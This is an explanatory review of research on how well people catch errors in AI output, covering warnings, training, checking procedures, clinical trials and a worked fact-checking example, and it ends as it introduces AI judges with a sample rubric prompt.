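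Feigh uses airport screening to illustrate the problem of when to stop, but people who use AI describe something similar. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users, several of whom checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low. One examined the system's work at first but stopped after seeing that it was "doing a good job". Stopping can be a sensible way to save time, but it is risky because the decision rests on the errors the person has noticed so far, and someone who has stopped looking will not notice many more.

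Another difficulty is that the person still has to answer for decisions that the machine makes in practice. Feigh cites the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 called this the "responsibility-authority double bind". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies such ideas to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask the user for permission along the way. The user has to pursue their own goal, judge each request and foresee what might go wrong, often faster than they can read. Some users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

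Mitchell and colleagues also draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which lack of practice leaves even experienced operators unprepared to step in when the system fails. For AI agents, the evidence on responsibility and fatigue is weaker than the evidence for automation bias because it comes largely from users' own reports and comparisons with older machines.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people searched images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

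Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. Adding checkers may not help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting makes a group more reliable only if its members are usually right.

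There are at least two explanations. One is that people become readier to say "nothing there". Epping and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the finding that people raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. In signal detection theory, *d′* could stay the same while the catch rate and the false-rejection rate both fall. The other is that people's attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Haste also causes some misses, since observers can catch some of their own mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last response.

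If the effect carries over to AI output, a checker's catch rate will fall as the AI improves. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 answers and its error rate drops from 10% to 1%. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, the checker would miss 16 of 100 errors before the improvement and 3 of 10 after it. Fewer errors get through after the improvement, but missed errors fall only about fivefold while total errors fall tenfold, and each check is worth less than it would be with a constant catch rate.

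The size of the effect may be quite different for text. In these experiments, people looked at an image and said whether it contained a known kind of target. Someone checking a report can look things up, which should make errors easier to catch, but the errors have no typical appearance, which should make them harder to catch.

The effect is also hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that increased detection was adding occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

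Epping and colleagues tried a similar method on a platform where people label medical images for a chance at rewards. Labellers received feedback on some of the images, for which the answers were known. When the share of cancerous cells among these images was raised from 20% to 50%, but kept at 20% among the others, labellers made fewer misses. Misses and false alarms became more evenly balanced, which suggests that the labellers had become more suspicious rather than better at telling the cells apart. An employer could similarly plant known errors in the AI output that reviewers see, but should expect them to reject more correct output too.

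### What careful users do differently

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people recruited from two universities did three tasks with a chatbot that gave them plausible false information. They ranked survival equipment by importance, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers chose these tasks because each requires a different way of checking: common sense for the equipment, the article itself for the summary, and a web search for the trip. They recorded every click, scroll, keystroke and paste, and measured over-reliance by how much of the false information ended up in the participants' final answers.

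Participants who relied least on the chatbot read the task carefully at the start. After checking the chatbot's response, they worked more independently, and they often edited text after pasting it. Those who relied on it most tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's response. Some of them suspected a problem and hesitated, but they asked the same chatbot follow-up questions, which gave them no independent evidence, and then accepted the false information.

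These are correlations, so making people read the instructions might not make them catch more errors. Participants who were less interested or less knowledgeable might have skipped the reading and missed the errors for that reason. Liu and colleagues also set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help, which may have encouraged copying.

People are not good at judging how well they have checked. After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that caused a visible failure, or had a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. When the failure was visible,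 they readily recognised that the code was faulty. Similarly, outside programming, one interviewee started verifying things again after finding that an AI had cited a nonexistent article.

A visible failure prompts people to look for errors, but many errors in AI output cause no visible failure. Researchers have therefore tried other prompts while people are using the AI. Only a trial that includes both right and wrong output can show whether such a prompt helps people tell the two apart or just makes them reject more of both.

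### Warnings

The simplest way to prompt people to check is a disclaimer like the one under ChatGPT's answers. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students, who chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their minds. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

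This trial can't show whether warnings help people catch errors, because the researchers made every case ambiguous enough to fit both diagnoses. It measures only whether a warning makes people less willing to take advice. The students already gave the advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research, so a warning had little room to lower it further. The estimate is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis with a warning runs from about half to more than two and a half times the odds without one.

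Vicente and Matute had more success. In their first experiment, they told some of the 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasising the errors made students less likely to follow wrong advice. This result concerns only wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether students also rejected more right advice. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

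The two sets of results may differ because the tasks were different. Anyone who looked carefully at the tissue samples could see that the AI was wrong, so getting people to look was enough. The medical students had no such way to settle the question, and a warning gives people a reason to check without helping them do it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific information seems to work better. In one of the studies, people who read a description of where the AI tended to fail caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. Such a description lets people focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong, but someone first has to find out which those are.

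### Sources and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than explanations did. With sources, people accepted more of Theta's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so their discernment improved. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by more than sources did, but they also raised acceptance of wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

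Sources help only if they are relevant and someone reads them, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people felt more confident in their answers when they saw sources or explanations.

Contradictions within an explanation also made people more careful. For example, an explanation might list three Summer Olympics in Paris and two in Tokyo, then conclude that Tokyo has hosted more. People caught more wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was none. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three answers may have been easier to reject for other reasons, since the contradictions arose naturally in text from real AI systems. The comparison also included no right answers, so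 it gives no false-rejection rate.

### Giving reasons and answering first

Another approach is to make accepting an answer take more effort. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and an AI model suggested eight changes to it. By design, four were sound and four were flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to briefly explain each decision.

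| | Flawed suggestions rejected (*c*) | Sound suggestions rejected (*r*) | *d′* from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept or reject only** | 35% | 19% | 0.5 |
| **Written reason required** | 59% | 14% | 1.3 |

The requirement raised the catch rate by 24 percentage points, while the false-rejection rate fell slightly, possibly by chance. This is good evidence that students became more discerning and not merely more suspicious. Both groups saw a note saying that AI content can include mistakes, but the students who had only this note still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions.

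Among students who did not simply accept all eight suggestions, the median time spent deciding was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without. With those three extra minutes of work, students rejected about one more of the four flawed suggestions they each saw.

Many of the reasons students wrote were superficial. They defended flawed suggestions with phrases like "stronger evidence", without asking whether the evidence was real or relevant, and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Requiring written reasons may have worked partly by slowing students down. It can't supply missing knowledge, and students who had to write reasons still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions. If people had to give reasons every day, they might get used to writing stock phrases, and a single class exercise could not show whether that happens.

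Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is an older idea, meant to reduce anchoring. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 199 online workers, using a simulated AI rather than a language model. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and choose a similar-tasting substitute that had less. Some made a choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and still others had to click a button to see it. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

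The main result combines the three designs, so it does not show how much answering first contributed. It also concerns cases in which the AI was wrong. People caught more errors in those cases, but they were not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it against both. The medical students in the disclaimer trial also answered first and rarely changed their minds, but no group saw ChatGPT's diagnosis from the start, so answering first may not have been the reason.

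Even with these designs, participants sometimes followed wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so companies that want satisfied users have little reason to adopt them. People who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most from the designs, though they may have needed the least help.

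## Whether people can be trained to check AI output

Features such as a required written reason or a delayed answer help only in software that includes them. Someone who had learned to check well could check the output of any system, so training would be more valuable if it worked. Training can teach how language models work, which kinds of question a particular model tends to get wrong, or a procedure for checking an answer. Courses in "AI literacy" usually mix these, but the evidence for each is different.

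In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of the university students surveyed agreed that they should verify AI output, but they reported less progress in judging whether it was accurate. One of them asks the chatbot for a link to each paper it cites and then checks whether the paper exists. This catches invented references, but not real papers whose findings the chatbot has misreported.

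### Facts about how models work

A typical lesson explains that chatbots produce likely words and sometimes invent things, so users should be careful. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested such a lesson, in written form, on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes on a text about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's real answers, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

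| | Wrong answers rejected (*c*) | Right answers rejected (*r*) | *d′* from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Introduction only** | 44% | 19% | 0.7 |
| **Full text** | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |

Across both groups, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who read the full text accepted fewer than the others (48.7% against 55.9%), but that difference could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. The rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant.

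Suspicion alone does not explain these averages. If the text had only made pupils readier to reject answers, leaving *d′* unchanged, their catch rate should have risen to about 65%. The text may also have made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though 36 pupils are too few to settle that. Thinking for longer didn't clearly help them tell the two apart either. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but pupils who spent longer on the right answers rejected more of them.

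Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, which makes suspicious checkers look more accurate than they would if errors were rarer. If only one in ten answers had been wrong and both rates had stayed the same, pupils with the full text would have made the right decision 62% of the time, compared with 77% for the others.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems that earlier experiments used.

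A briefing also does not have to make people doubt everything. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught American adults about persuasion strategies that recur in false claims, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. Some participants also read a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. The 749 participants then rated how believable they found a mix of true claims and false, AI-generated ones.

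The full briefing did not significantly improve discernment on average, but when people were unfamiliar with the topic, it widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), and belief in true claims stayed the same. However, the false claims were misinformation written to persuade. A wrong dosage in an AI summary comes with no appeal to fear, so learning to look for such appeals would not help a reader notice it.

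Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case. After consulting a chatbot, 65 students improved their diagnoses and 26 made them worse. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they noticed its influence but did not reliably recognise whether it had helped. Because every student attended the lecture, the study cannot show whether it reduced the number whose diagnoses got worse.

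### Where a particular model fails

As described earlier, telling people where an AI tends to fail, such as on probability questions, seems to work better than a general warning. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues built a process for producing such lessons. They collected questions that an AI had got right or wrong, used software to find and describe patterns among the failures, and taught people these patterns. The lessons made people more accurate at classifying pictures with help from an image-recognition system, but did not help them answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with GPT-3.5-turbo.

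Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching, and defined two measures for a group of similar questions:

- Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group.
- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

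Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the questions are about probability, and it gets 20 of those wrong. Probability then has a coverage of 20%, because it accounts for 20 of the 100 errors, and an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. Someone who stopped using the model for probability would avoid 20 errors but give up 40 right answers. A useful pattern needs high coverage, so that teaching it prevents many errors, and a high error ratio, so that people don't give up too many right answers.

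Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5 and looked for such groups in 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. A person who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still be unprepared for almost 89% of its errors.

The patterns existed, but software did not describe them well. When Stringham and colleagues compared automatic descriptions with the known patterns, the method Mozannar's team had used scored at most 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving GPT-4o the failed questions and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases. The earlier lessons may therefore have failed partly because they were inaccurate.

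The lessons may also have failed because of how Mozannar's team measured success. Someone who correctly distrusts the model on a chemistry question but knows no chemistry is still likely to give a wrong final answer. So Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to predict whether the model could be trusted with a question, without answering it themselves. The researchers reused the earlier lessons and asked the same questions before and after teaching. Eighteen people improved, and the average gain was large relative to the variation in people's scores (Cohen's *d* of 0.88, where 0.8 is conventionally large).

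Participants' accuracy in predicting the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. In the subjects that got worse, participants seem to have applied descriptions that did not really fit the question. A short rule such as "the model is good at computing" is easy to remember but leaves the learner to decide what counts as computing.

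This study is weak evidence that the lessons would work elsewhere. It had no control group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions a second time. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a trial run with online workers produced many careless or confused answers. Participants also judged questions before seeing any AI output, so they were deciding when to use a model, which is useful but does not involve finding the error in a particular answer.

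Lessons about failures also go out of date. The participants learned the weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, and the comparison with GPT-4o shows how much these can change between models. A company that taught its staff this way would have to repeat the analysis for each new model, and it would need to collect more questions to find enough errors in a more accurate one.

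### A procedure for checking

A procedure such as opening the cited source should stay useful for longer, because it works whichever model wrote the citation. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how chatbots can fail. They then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half of these prompts without telling the pupils.

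The 76 pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among 40 pupils who had not. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They accepted good prompts about as often as the others (74.4% against 79.2%). Their final answers averaged 11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others.

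These results are better than those of the Estonian text, but the pupils learned a different skill, which was noticing an incomplete question or an inadequate answer. The workshop did not teach them to check facts against outside sources, and the experiment did not test whether they could. They were not clearly better even at telling good prompts from poor ones (*d′* of 0.53 against 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance). Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had.

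The comparison is also less reliable than a randomised one. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. The analysis accounts for each pupil giving several answers but not for pupils sharing a class and teacher, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

Asking a chatbot follow-up questions is also a limited check, because it may repeat the user's own mistakes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Users' errors spread into the AI's advice and made the final rankings worse. When users had been trained to write prompts, the AI copied their wrong rankings less directly, but their errors still affected its advice. Everyone received some form of training, so practice may explain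 part of the improvement. Someone who wants a second opinion from a chatbot should at least ask for it before sharing their own answer.

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a larger trial with 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China. The trial randomly assigned 24 classes to have AI, a checklist, both or neither during four weekly lessons on career decisions. The checklist's steps were to define the decision, review the evidence and its uncertainty, compare alternatives, clarify criteria, and update the choice as students learned more. Teachers shortened the prompts over the lessons until only a final cue remained.

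Withdrawing the checklist is a good test of whether students have learned the procedure or merely followed instructions. But Xiong's entry in the trial registry contains no results. Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, more than three months after data collection ended, so outsiders can't use the registry to confirm that the main measures were chosen before the results were known. Dropout was also uneven. In the test of how students used AI advice, 114 of the 120 students with both AI and the checklist took part, compared with 103 of the 120 with AI alone. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, the AI-only group's results would be inflated, making the checklist look less effective than it was.

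### Lateral reading

Lateral reading, which comes from professional fact-checkers, is the checking procedure with the longest record. A person leaves an unfamiliar web page to see what other sources say about its claims or its author. Most people instead study the page itself, where polished design and confident wording can mislead them.

Schools can teach students to check sources. In a controlled study in Lincoln, Nebraska, pupils whose teachers taught them lateral reading nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices about sources, according to the study's leader in Education Week (2023). The same article cites a Canadian study in which students used fact-checking techniques six times as often after seven hours of teaching. Such multiples depend on the starting point, though. A rise from 5% to 30%, for example, is sixfold but leaves most students not using the techniques.

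Teachers have adapted the method to chatbots. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson in which students use lateral reading to evaluate AI answers, and Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has students investigate individual claims from a chatbot. These are lesson plans, not experiments, and the method may not transfer completely. A reader can often judge a website by finding out who runs it and why, but knowing which company runs a chatbot is little help in judging whether a particular claim in its answer is right. The reader therefore has to check one claim at a time.

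### Whether the skill lasts

Correcting someone's false belief is easier than teaching them to correct the next one themselves. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues compared the two in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), using real photographs with false captions in the United States, India and Singapore. One group discussed each claim with a chatbot that asked questions about the image, the source and the evidence before giving its verdict. Other participants got links, a written explanation or no help.

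Among about 2,200 people, the chatbot slightly improved users' immediate ability to tell true claims from false ones (Cohen's *d* of 0.097). A week later, without help, its users did no better than people who had received no help at all. Their scores had fallen slightly relative to that group's, although the pooled result was not statistically significant. In India, the decline was similar for claims the chatbot had discussed and for new ones. Guiding people through a procedure once evidently did not teach them to use it alone.

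Repeated help from an AI did no better at improving people's own judgment in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). Sixty-seven people judged news headlines with images in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. Discussion raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

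That fall does not prove that AI damaged their judgement. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the AI, did not change significantly over the month, which suggests that tiredness or temporary dependence explains some of the later fall. The study also had no group that did the same task without AI. The false items were machine-generated, so the task partly measured whether people could recognise an artificial image rather than check a claim. The study does show that a month of conversations with an accurate AI brought no measurable improvement in unaided judgement.

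The AI in both experiments was designed to correct beliefs, and neither experiment gave people extended practice with feedback on their own checking. Longer courses could still work, but they may need refreshers. Jaidka and colleagues cite research in which gains from media-literacy teaching faded without reinforcement. They also cite an hour-long training session in India that produced no measurable improvement.

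### Knowing the subject

With a procedure, people know where to look, but they still have to understand what they find. An article in Education Week (2024) criticises the advice to be sceptical of anything that "sounds fishy", because students are at school to learn things they don't yet know. A history student who has never studied the Marshall Plan cannot tell when an account of it sounds odd.

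The Estonian pupils also show that spotting a problem is not enough to get the right answer. They rejected 69 wrong answers from ChatGPT but chose the right answer in only 22 of those cases. In the other 47, they chose a different wrong answer. Rejecting wrong output is still useful if it leads someone to ask an expert, but the pupils had nobody to ask.

Expertise matters most when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, a large drop even for the very experienced group. A hospital that assessed its staff only when the AI was right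 would hardly have noticed the difference between the two groups.

Novices may also get less from good advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests a reason: physicians use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople and less experienced clinicians are more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians were also prone to anchoring, and deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first.

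*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to corroborate. Beginners find more AI output hard to corroborate than experts do. This may be why a general course in AI cannot replace learning the subject, even if the course teaches good habits.

Some teachers therefore have students practice checking AI output as part of learning a subject. *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) reports interviews with 12 physics professors, seven of whom had students critically evaluate AI output. One sets exam questions in which students have to find the errors in an AI-written solution. Students need to know physics to do this, and looking for errors may teach them more of it. However, if every solution contains an error, the exam rewards suspicion, a flaw that Peh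 and colleagues warn about. The interviews also cannot show how much students improve.

### Physicians with AI training

Doctors know their subject, so their results help show what general AI training adds. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports the trial of flawed ChatGPT suggestions mentioned earlier. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

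Physicians who saw only error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who saw some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages understate the harm per error, because half of the cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the unadjusted gap on the flawed ones was about 23 points. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

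After twenty hours of training, physicians still lost points on cases where the AI's suggestions were flawed. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced that loss. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given partly flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done alone.

A related trial from Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include physicians without AI. Among the 58 trained physicians who completed it, those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they must have missed some of its good reasoning, either by rejecting it or by not asking. Because all the physicians had taken the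 training, this trial can't measure its effect either, but it shows how a course that only warned physicians about errors could do harm, by leading them to use even less of the model's good reasoning.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the next trial in this line of work, which tested giving physicians more information about each suggestion. Seventy-two physicians judged six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three of the cases the suggestions contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The case ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

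Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All of them had some training; FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* lists at least 10 hours as the entry requirement. So the cues added something that training had not, most likely a hint about which cases to examine. The overall score covers both sound and flawed suggestions, so it would have fallen if the cues had made physicians reject a lot of good advice. But it doesn't show separately how often physicians caught flawed suggestions and how often they rejected sound ones.

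The cues may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models may make it too, and the user would then see a green light.

### Checking one paragraph

The following invented paragraph contains a citation, a percentage and a causal claim. Suppose a chatbot wrote it for a head teacher who is deciding whether to give pupils a short text about AI:

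Lessons about AI can backfire. In an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), reading about how ChatGPT works led pupils to accept 52.1% of its wrong answers.

Nothing in it looks odd, and the paper is real. A check could go like this:

1. **Split it into claims.** The paragraph asserts that the experiment exists, that pupils who read the text accepted 52.1% of wrong answers, that reading the text caused this, and that lessons about AI can backfire. Each of these could be wrong while the others are right.

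2. **Find the source independently.** The head teacher searches for the authors and the subject outside the chatbot and opens the paper. It exists, and its title already says that the lesson did "not reduce" over-reliance, which is different from increasing it. Someone who stopped after confirming that the paper exists would approve the paragraph.

3. **Find out what the percentage measures.** The figure of 52.1% is in the paper, but it describes all 36 pupils, including those who read only the introduction. The figure for the 19 pupils who read the full text is 48.7%. The two groups' figures can confirm this: (19 × 48.7 + 17 × 55.9) ÷ 36 is about 52.1.

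4. **Look for the comparison behind the causal claim.** To say that the text led pupils to accept wrong answers, one needs to know how many they would have accepted without it. The other group accepted 55.9%, which is more, and the difference may be chance. The causal claim has no support.

5. **Ask what is missing.** Before rereading the paragraph, the head teacher writes down what a decision about the text would require: its effect on wrong answers, its effect on right answers, and the number of pupils. The paragraph leaves out the last two. The paper reports that pupils with the full text rejected 36.8% of right answers, against 19.1% for the others.

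6. **Decide, and correct what can be corrected.** The paragraph fails as written. Oddly, its opening sentence is defensible, because the text did seem to backfire, but by making pupils reject good answers. An accurate version would say so and give the sample size.

7. **Look for other evidence.** One experiment with 36 pupils is little to base a school's policy on. A search for similar studies would turn up the five-minute text that reduced both kinds of mistake, and the head teacher might then decide to test the lesson on a few classes first.

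None of the studies described here tested this whole sequence. It combines lateral reading with the claim-by-claim checking that Ma describes for scientific papers, and the fifth step is meant to address omissions. The sequence takes much longer than reading two sentences. For a paragraph with little at stake, it would be reasonable to stop after opening the source and finding the number, which would have revealed the mistake in this case.

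To use the procedure, the head teacher also has to understand why a causal claim needs a comparison group and be able to find the right figure in the results. Someone who had memorized the seven steps without this knowledge could complete them all and still approve the paragraph.

### What a convincing trial would measure

A convincing trial would randomly assign people to training or to an equally long lesson on something else, then have both groups judge the same AI output, some of it right and some wrong. The researchers should report separately how often each group caught wrong output and how often it rejected right output. Questionnaires can't replace such a test, because in the French workshop study, pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and thinking habits did not reliably predict how they dealt with the chatbot or how well they did.

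The trial also has to be large enough. Pupils in the Estonian experiment varied widely in the share of wrong answers they accepted (the standard deviation was about 29 percentage points). With that much variation, a trial would need roughly 130 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement in the catch rate. It would need more if it assigned whole classes to each group, because pupils in the same class tend to be similar.

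The choice of errors in a test matters as much as their number. Planted errors are convenient because the researchers know where they are, but they may be easier or harder to find than a model's own mistakes. A good test would include omissions and real mistakes, and experts would establish the correct answers independently. It would also make errors about as rare as they are in practice, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

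Xiong's design tests students' judgement with ten pieces of AI advice. Some are sound, and each of the others contains a factual error, ignores a constraint, conflicts with the person's values or lacks necessary information. Students get credit only if they respond suitably to the advice, reach a judgement that fits the case and explain their response adequately. This scoring is useful because students can't easily do well by guessing or by rejecting everything.

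Researchers could find out whether the skill lasts by testing people again weeks later, with new material and no reminders. Using a different model for the second test would show whether people had learned to check AI output in general or only to spot one model's typical errors. Testing people in a subject they know and in one they don't would show how far a checking procedure can make up for missing knowledge. A trial with physicians would need trained and untrained groups, each tested with flawed AI suggestions, with sound ones and without AI.

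Finally, the trial should record how long each check takes, because catching more errors may not be worth the extra time. Suppose 20 hours of training raised the catch rate by ten percentage points, one output in ten was wrong, and catching an error saved 270 minutes after the time spent fixing it. The training would save an average of 2.7 minutes per output, so a checker would make up the 20 hours after about 440 outputs. If the training also made each check three minutes longer, the checker would never make up that time.

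## How AI judges work and how accurate they are

Training people to check AI output takes time, and so does each check, so many organisations have a second language model do the checking. This AI judge is usually an ordinary chatbot model. A developer writes a prompt that contains the original request, the output to check, the standard the output should meet and the verdicts the judge may give. A program sends the prompt to the model, extracts the verdict from the reply and repeats this for thousands of outputs.

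### Three ways to ask for a verdict

A rubric is a list of criteria, and the judge decides whether an output meets each one. Here is an invented prompt for a shop that uses AI to answer its customers:

> Decide whether the draft reply meets this criterion: "Gives the correct last day for returns, which is 30 days after delivery." Explain your reasoning in one sentence, then answer MET, UNMET or CANNOT ASSESS. The customer wrote: "My kettle arrived on 3 May. How long do I have to return it?" The draft reply is: "You can return your kettle until 12 June."

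A correct verdict would be: "Thirty days after 3 May is 2 June, so the date is wrong. UNMET." The program records the last word, and the share of replies marked MET is the pass rate.

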